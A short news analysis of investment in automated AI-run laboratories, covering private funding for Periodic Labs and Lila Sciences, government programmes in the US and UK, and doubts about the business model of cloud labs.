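Investors are spending heavily on purpose-built laboratories. Techpolitik reports that Periodic Labs raised $300 million in its first funding round and Lila Sciences raised $235 million. Both companies are building automated laboratories, which Lila calls "AI Science Factories", together with the AI systems that will direct them. Periodic wants to generate new experimental data for its models.

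Governments are paying for shared facilities and standards. The US National Science Foundation's $380 million network of cloud labs is one of the larger commitments. The Genesis Mission, which the US Department of Energy has led since it began in November 2025, aims to connect federal supercomputers, scientific data and laboratories, including automated ones. In Britain, the research agency ARIA doubled funding for its AI Scientist programme to £6 million, shared among 12 projects, and the government's Sovereign AI Unit asked for proposals for autonomous laboratories. The US standards agency NIST is working on common standards.

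The £6 million works out to about half a million pounds per project, enough for a small team and a few instruments. Private companies can build whole laboratories around one purpose, but they have less reason to share their data. A field will probably need public funding to build its own equivalent of the Protein Data Bank.

Techpolitik, whose authors invest in technology companies, doubts that running experiments for paying customers will grow as cloud computing did, because nearly every business needs a server but few need a chemistry laboratory, and those that do need it irregularly. Periodic and Lila avoid this problem by using their laboratories for their own research. They will have to earn back the cost from the materials and drugs they discover, and there seems to be little public evidence so far of what those discoveries are worth.
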